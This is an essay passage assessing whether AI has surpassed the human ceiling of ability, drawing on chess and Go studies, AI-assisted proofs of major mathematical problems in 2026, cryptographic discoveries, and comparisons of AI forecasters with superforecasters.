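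A person probably also couldn't reach AlphaZero's level by playing for 12,000 years. Researchers who followed international players' ratings for decades found that the players improved more and more slowly and then levelled off. AlphaZero therefore seems to be what Chollet's definition allows for, a system that learns inefficiently but can become very skilled. It is good evidence that capabilities exist above the best human level, but it doesn't provide any evidence that a mind must learn more from each observation to reach them.

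AlphaZero learned without human games, but its designers wrote the search method, matched the network to the grid of the board and gave the program the exact rules. Because the rules were exact, every simulated game was as good as a real one. Few other fields can be simulated this accurately. A biologist can't run 44 million drug trials in nine hours, as AlphaZero did with games of chess, and a simulation of the human body would contain errors that more practice would not remove.

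### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Human players already knew much of what AlphaZero learned. It discovered all 12 of the most popular human openings without ever seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, also found many human chess concepts in its network.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it rejected, and treated each pattern of network activity that was stronger in the chosen line as a candidate concept. They then tried to teach each candidate to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by showing it example positions, and dropped 97.6% of the candidates at this stage. They removed 27.1% of the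 rest because human games could account for them as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

After 50 passes through a small set of these examples, the weaker version handled new positions of the same kind as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Well-chosen examples can replace a lot of undirected practice, at least when a strong teacher is available to choose them.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took the lessons. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

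| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough that, several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. People can follow this explanation, and players already knew each of its parts but had not thought of combining them here.

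The experiment is small, and some of the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, and no comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles to rule this out. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With only four puzzles per concept, we can't tell whether the other five were too hard for people or the result was chance.

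Still, the study is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that people could not understand a machine's ideas even when shown them. It cannot rule that version out, because the method finds only concepts with a simple form in the network, and the researchers kept only those that another learner could pick up from examples. Understanding an idea also does not make a person play as well as AlphaZero, because players have to spot solutions themselves during a game. One grandmaster called a solution "hard to spot" even after seeing it.

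### Go professionals after AlphaGo

After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 (Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*), so the program that defeated Ke was itself far from perfect.

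*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured what professionals learned from such programs. The study used 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each, KataGo estimated how much the human move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice.

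Human Go play improved little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and then improved sharply. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance, and moves that took a game into a sequence nobody had played before improved by about 1.1 points. These new moves had been 0.6 points worse than ordinary ones, and became almost as good. The gains are per move, and each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

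Shin's team checked whether players had just memorised the machine's moves. They left out the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest had still improved. Moves after the 20th had also improved, and by that point 99% of games no longer follow any known sequence. Players seem to have learned something general about which positions are good.

KataGo produced these scores and is also the kind of program people were studying, so the scores could partly reflect players copying its preferred moves. But it also judges moves far better than any human. A natural experiment supports the view that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The paper also describes a study in which the gains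 levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

The new ideas did not overturn human theory. Beheim's records show a burst of change in the first two moves in 2018, which soon faded, and no new families of openings. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that over 300 years of recorded games, human moves increasingly matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero. People were therefore already moving towards the machine's style of play, which fits the view that civilisation would eventually find the same ideas. But Shin's data show that professionals made little progress in two generations, then learned a good deal within a few years once they could study a machine's moves.

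### A ring that fools the programs

Strong Go programs also misjudge a kind of position that amateurs easily learn to handle. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find positions that KataGo handles badly. The program learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then to surround and capture the ring, because KataGo does not detect the danger in time. A Go expert on the team learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

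More search did not cure the problem, since the attack could succeed even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested three other defences, and new attackers got past all of them:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. A new attacker still won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, at 65,536 search steps per move.
- The researchers put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 steps per move.
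- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, which also lost to ring attacks.

A person who understands why a ring can be captured can recognise rings of any size, with any stones inside. The programs learned to defend against the rings in their training, then lost to slightly different ones. They had not learned the general idea, even from many examples in which it decided the game. Tseng's team suspects that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share.

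KataGo still plays far better than people in ordinary games, but its vulnerability to the ring strategy shows that a program can be superhuman on average without understanding the game better than people in every respect. People could have used the strategy all along, but Wang's team found it by training another machine.

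## Mathematics and cryptography: insight or scale

In mathematics, as in Go, exact rules settle whether an answer is right, but there is no opponent and so no rating to compare. The evidence consists of problems that people had failed to solve and AI then solved, most of them in 2026. Five factors could explain each success:

- *A new idea.* The model thought of something that nobody had thought of before.
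- *Volume of search.* It tried far more approaches than people had time for.
- *Breadth of reading.* It knew results from many fields and connected some that no single person had learned.
- *Automatic checking.* A computer could quickly tell good attempts from bad ones.
- *Earlier human work.* People had already done most of what the solution required.

A new idea is the most direct evidence that a mind can do what others can't. A large search is weaker evidence, since more people or more time could in principle cover the same ground. Breadth of knowledge is harder to classify, because a team that divides up the reading may still miss connections between fields.

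Automatic checking usually relies on Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step, so a proof that passes is correct as long as the statement in Lean matches the one people meant to prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people have had to retract several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but so far none that had one.

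### Counterexamples

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only very slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics to find arrangements with more pairs than Erdős conjectured. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), people substantially improved the result within weeks, so they must have understood it well. Breadth of reading best explains this case, because the connection was new but both fields already existed.

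In July an AI model refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches the space near each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. With one variable this is obvious, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. With more variables, it had been an open problem for 87 years.

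Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5. A colleague had suggested the problem, and the model worked on it during the football World Cup final. The counterexample is easy to check. One calculation shows that the determinant is constant, and another shows that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Several mathematicians soon confirmed it.

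People could have checked an example just as easily at any time in those 87 years, so easy checking doesn't explain how the model found one. A reader can also confirm every line of the calculation without seeing why such a map should exist. The blog Noahpinion reports that even Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, used AI to help understand the solution.

An earlier project is a much clearer case of scale. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes programs that construct possible solutions, scores them automatically and modifies the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 and equalled it on 36. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert might have matched any one of the results in a few months. At three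 months each, the 23 improvements would have taken an expert about six years.

### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call *blowup*. Real fluids can't do this because they consist of molecules, but the equations treat a fluid as continuous.

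Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the solution to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers were looking for blowup with computer simulations. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead worked by hand, adding together infinitely many layers of fluid motion, each driven by a smooth outside force. By 2023 they had produced a blowup in the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But the combined force from all the layers was not smooth, and the official version of the problem requires a smooth force.

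OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026 that its agents had solved the problem with a smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they worked. Researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the question, asking some to prove that blowup is impossible and others to find an example. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, blowup in the Euler equations with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to this one and showed them the Euler solution. Another program collected the most useful findings from each group and passed them on.

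A group of about 10,000 agents found the answer 88 hours after the effort began. It is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. As it speeds up, several terms in the equations become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth.

The agents used about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or roughly 100 billion words. One person talking for eight hours a day would take nearly 4,000 years to say that many words, and 400 people would take about ten years. By this crude comparison, the effort was well below that of the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence. It was still a far larger search than any real group of specialists had attempted.

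Volume and earlier human work both contributed a great deal here. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. But the agents had to find the exact cancellation that people had not found. The Lean check took another 17 hours and confirmed the proof after it was finished, so it did not guide the search.

This proof may be easier for people to read than the size of the search suggests. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes the vortex in physical terms in four pages and outlines the argument in another 18, before about a hundred pages of detail.

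### Who deserves the credit

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were also working on the problem. They had spent about a year extending the Spanish method with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI says it began its effort on September 1 because of a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster.

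Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this work, and suggests that the company may have benefited from what he and Alpöge typed into its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the unpublished work. In its September statement, it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Later that month, according to Live Science, it said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

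The dispute makes some difference to how impressive the machine's work was. Researchers who hear even a vague rumour learn that a problem is within reach and worth spending millions of dollars on, which is what the effort cost according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Details of the method would have helped much more, by showing the agents where to look. But the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their method. So the solution depended heavily on human ideas whichever side is right.

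On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a blowup without any outside force, again with a lot of help from AI. So progress did not require a huge group of agents, although AI models had also improved since September.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

On October 6 OpenAI published several hundred more results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that most of them came from a single prompt, so expert guidance during the work can't explain most of them.

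One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns long lists of rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is *NP-hard* to distinguish lists in which almost all the rules can hold at once from lists in which almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

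The conjecture matters because it implies that many standard approximations are the best available. Suppose you want to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A well-known method always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the proof on the evening of its release. In messages that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, she describes "a completely new bizarre code" built recursively. A *code* here is a way of writing out a solution with so much repetition that a checker can catch mistakes by reading only a few symbols. The proof uses neither of the two standard codes, the long code and the short code.

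This is good evidence that the idea was new, because Moshkovitz knew the existing approaches very well and would probably have recognised a familiar one. It is less clear that the problem required such a strange idea, because Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof based on another code, which she considers natural.

She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what one part of the construction achieved, and it put the answer together from claims scattered throughout the text. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. Part of the problem is bad writing, which a clearer paper would fix.

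Another of the October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts understood the proof within two weeks. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It used techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, and both men helped explain it. The AI's broad knowledge and earlier human work account for much of this success, though specialists who knew the techniques had not seen how to combine them.

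Others strengthened the result the same month in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) proved a related result. A person supplied the idea, an OpenAI model wrote the first proof, and the person then improved it.

A proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from quantum computing, followed in early November. Quantum computers can answer some carefully structured questions after reading exponentially less of the data than ordinary computers need. The conjecture implies that quantum computers almost never have such a large advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. The Quantum Insider reported that month that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson wrote that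 human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Their understanding doesn't show how the system found the proof, which could have come from one excellent idea or after thousands of failed attempts.

Two laboratories solved the same famous problem on the same day, so one lucky run by one system could not have produced both proofs. The *determinant* and the *permanent* are two ways of combining a square grid of numbers into one, and their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic published a proof of this conjecture on November 23 and OpenAI published another later that day. Anthropic's proof establishes a somewhat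 higher minimum number of steps for the permanent than OpenAI's does.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A simple estimate treats each whole number x above 1 as if it had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. For numbers up to a trillion, this predicts about 37,607,950,000 primes, and the true number is about 38,000 lower.

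The hypothesis implies that for numbers up to n, the error never grows much larger than √n, which is a million in this example, so for very large n the estimate gets roughly the first half of the digits right. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis guaranteed roughly the first eighth. Before October, nobody could guarantee any fixed share of the digits.

On November 20, Alpöge released a proof made with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of a method by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had used the method on a similar problem, to limit how many points lie on a certain kind of curve. The method builds a function that has a repeated zero at each of those points. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for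 20 of them, there can be at most 50 points.

Repeated zeros depend on derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge had been combining two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. There, they imitated repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed making the chain √X steps long, where X is the size of the numbers involved, so numbers up to a million would need a thousand steps. Alpöge considered this the suggestion most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

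The proof contains new ideas from both Alpöge and the model. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. Alpöge says he guided the model at first, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline in the statement covers 41 days and starts with another OpenAI result, on Stepanov's method, from October 6. So the work built on other machines' results as well as human ones.

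The proof also draws on an unusual amount of existing mathematics. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. No specialist has mastered all of that, and Alpöge admitted not having mastered all the mathematics surrounding the proof yet.

In March, Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof apparently did not need a new type of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. The comparison is misleading because even a large search will fail unless the model is good at choosing which paths to try.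 A proof of 100 steps, with ten plausible continuations at each, would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible paths, far too many for any computer to search.

Alessandro Masullo has written a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Masullo says it is far from finished, and readers using AI models reported problems within hours of its release. If somebody repaired the proof, the hypothesis would be a clear example of a problem that machines solved sooner but people could also have solved.

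### From 17 million lines to a readable proof

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. The written version had reached more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge called that version an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at one page a minute for eight hours a day would take nearly a year and a half.

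People knew that the proof was correct long before they could follow it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several programs then checked the steps, and two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

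Of all the results of 2026, this one looked the most likely to be beyond human understanding. Aaronson expected that mathematicians would probably need years to reconstruct its ideas. But *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how the proof soon began to get shorter. One early guide took 265 pages and left 13 of its assumptions unproved. Before the end of November, Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had written a full argument that relies only on published mathematics and never refers to the Lean code. It follows someone else's shorter arrangement of Alpöge's proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on December 1 hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne explain the proof.

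A written proof doesn't guarantee that many people understand it, and few may ever know all the number theory this one uses. But most of the original length evidently came from how the machine wrote the proof, not from the argument itself. The case fits the universality view that people can follow any idea once somebody presents it well. It also shows how long it can take to explain a correct answer, even when many experts are trying.

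### Broken signatures and a false memory

Cryptography provides two smaller cases, in which people had been looking for an answer and missed it.

HAWK was a method for signing digital documents, designed so that even a quantum computer could not forge a signature. It was a candidate for an official US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a 128-bit key, this reduces the work of an attack from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

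Claude needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. That amount pays for many attempts, so we can't conclude that the attack came from a single insight. But it is less than many experts' annual salary, and the work didn't require thousands of agents. The designers' quick withdrawal suggests that they easily understood the attack, though human reviewers had not found it. Those reviewers may have had limited time for each candidate, so the result is only modest evidence that Claude is better at this work than the best cryptographers would be with the same number of hours.

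The other case was a historical puzzle about the "seed" numbers used in common US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied them without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. An NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people tried to guess the phrase.

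The recollection was wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal model had found the seeds' real source in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, which makes a secret weakness much less likely. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

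A wrong guess at a seed gives no hint of how close it is, so success depends on searching the right set of possibilities. The number of possible joke phrases is practically unlimited, but a year contains only about 32 million seconds, and an ordinary computer can quickly try each one as a starting time. A correct guess is also easy to confirm, because each seed is 160 bits long and an accidental match is almost impossible. The model's advantage was that it considered another explanation. Anyone with the same idea and a computer could have done the rest, so we can learn very little from this success about what people are capable of, though it does show how long a false assumption can mislead them.

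### Whether an answer is enough

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement in September 2026 called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

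Their argument makes sense because of how people used to solve hard problems. A mathematician who proved a famous conjecture almost always had to develop new concepts and explain them to others, and those concepts were often more useful than the theorem. A machine can prove a theorem without explaining the ideas behind the proof, so the number of famous problems it solves no longer measures how much anyone has learned.

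Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They think an argument only counts as a proof if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it, and that AI's arguments have not met this standard. This is partly a disagreement about the word "proof". The 17 million lines of checked code establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, whatever we call them. De Toffoli and Duede's claim about insight was also too broad, since experts had already explained the quasi-Riemann and Aaronson–Ambainis proofs.

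The evidence for a ceiling on human capability is different for solving problems than for understanding the solutions. Machines have solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but nobody has identified one of these results that people cannot understand when it is explained well. The Unique Games proof may take much longer to explain than the others, though one expert could outline its main construction on the first evening.

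The speed at which results arrive may also matter more than any individual result. The Decoder reports Tao's warning that proofs may come faster than people can review and process them. If a team of experts needed a month to understand each new proof and machines produced a hundred a month, the team would fall behind by another 99 proofs every month, even if it could understand any one of them.

### How to tell insight from volume

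The simplest test would give the same model the same problem with a hundredth of the computing power. OpenAI came close to running it when about 100 agents solved the Euler problem and about 10,000 solved Navier–Stokes. But these were different problems, and the larger group began with the Euler solution, so we don't know whether 100 agents could have solved Navier–Stokes.

One attempt with a smaller group would not be enough to show whether cooperation mattered. Suppose each group of 100 agents has a 1% chance of finding the proof. The chance that at least one of a hundred separate groups succeeds is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single success with 10,000 agents could therefore come from the number of attempts, even if each small group was very unlikely to succeed. If hundreds of small groups all failed but 10,000 agents who shared their findings kept succeeding, the advantage would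 come from cooperation, as in a collective superintelligence. If small groups often succeeded, the success would come mostly from the model itself.

In August 2026, someone who was not a mathematician asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's account, one copy of the model coordinated others for 54 hours. It often had them test an idea on a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to fail, because any argument that also worked for that function had to be wrong. The session used about 31 million tokens, roughly a four-thousandth of what the Navier–Stokes effort used.

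Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic says the attempt led to an unexpected new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis describes. Scientific American reported that mathematicians were impressed. So a fairly small search without expert guidance was enough to produce significant new mathematics, but not to prove the hypothesis. By November the model, the amount of computing, the available results and the human partner had all changed, so nobody can tell which change made the difference.

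Researchers could measure the value of earlier human work by training a model only on text from before 2021, when Martínez-Zoroa introduced the new method, and giving it the Navier–Stokes problem. They could measure the value of breadth by leaving out all the papers from one field that a proof relies on. They could also remove the tools for running and checking code. The most direct test of new ideas would compare an older model with a newer one on the same budget. OpenAI's success on Navier–Stokes can't serve as that test because OpenAI replaced its model with a better-trained version partway through the effort.

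Researchers would also have to report failures. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion tokens on all the problems in the September effort, so more than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The agents did not solve the other open Millennium Prize problems that month, though Alpöge and Claude solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

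## Forecasting and persuasion: how close people are to the limit

A forecast can't be checked until the event happens, whereas a computer can check a proof as soon as somebody writes it. Even a good forecast can look bad through bad luck. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" (particularly teams, perhaps with simple automated tools) at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

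People have minor weaknesses, such as giving an 80% chance to events that happen only 70% of the time. The essay doesn't settle how much of an advantage AI could gain from these weaknesses before the prediction fails.

### Scoring a forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- You say 80% and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
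- You say 80% and it doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If 80% is the best estimate the evidence can support, a forecaster who says 80% can expect an average Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16, which is the irreducible error. A forecaster who says 70% can expect 0.17. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the ten-point mistake, and the same rule holds for any probability. So a forecaster who scores only 0.01 worse than the best possible score is typically wrong by about ten percentage points. Forecasters with nearly the best possible Brier score can therefore still have a lot of room to improve their estimates.

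### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally good records at predicting world events. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were ahead of every model in October 2025. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026.

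AI models had likely caught up with superforecasters by July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of ForecastBench consists of *dataset questions*, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half is *market questions* from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Dataset questions suit machines because looking up a lot of data helps answer them. Market questions more often concern one-off events.

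The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The corresponding figures were 16% and 15% for xAI's submissions and 14% for Google DeepMind's. None of these is below the usual 5% threshold, so the test found no statistically significant difference between these systems and the superforecasters, though a real difference may still exist.

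The scores of superforecasters and the best AI stayed close into the autumn. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI and 62.8 for ordinary people, on an index where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, so both superforecasters and the best AI are still far from perfect foresight.

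This comparison relies on old human forecasts. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the latest models answered different ones. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and mostly worked alone, although research has found that teams outperform individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is good. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams, and ForecastBench has not tested teams.

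### Copying the market

ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so they can do quite well on market questions by copying it. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether entrants added anything to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median beat the market when tested on their own. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the entries that might have matched the market, but other people had singled out these two before the analysis, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

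The comparison is a little harsh on the entrants because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older price they saw. But ForecastBench's own baseline models didn't match even the older price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on the index, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, while copying it would have scored 70.9. Most of their apparent forecasting skill therefore came from the people betting on the events.

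Market prices probably left room for improvement in 2024. On 57 market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. By the squaring rule, the market's prices were typically at least 13 percentage points away from the best possible forecasts, though the uncertainty is large and the true figure could be as low as four points.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer contest, in which people and machines answer the same questions during the same season. Its analysts compare the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season with a comparison:

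| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The scores use logarithms of the probabilities. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave about 0.3% less.

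Individual professionals kept a clearer lead. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The bots did better as a team because their separate mistakes partly cancelled out, but adding weaker bots made the team worse. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

Bots also did well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, with the summer competition still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

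Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because no AI has clearly outperformed a trained team. But the bots closed almost the whole gap in about a year. Scores near zero are consistent with AI having levelled off at the human limit or being about to pass it, and the improvement from spring to summer was too small to distinguish the two. Professionals also use AI, so they may improve along with the machines, in which case a tie between the teams would be weak evidence about the limit.

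### Where the machines' skill comes from

De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI's main advantage is its capacity for research. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

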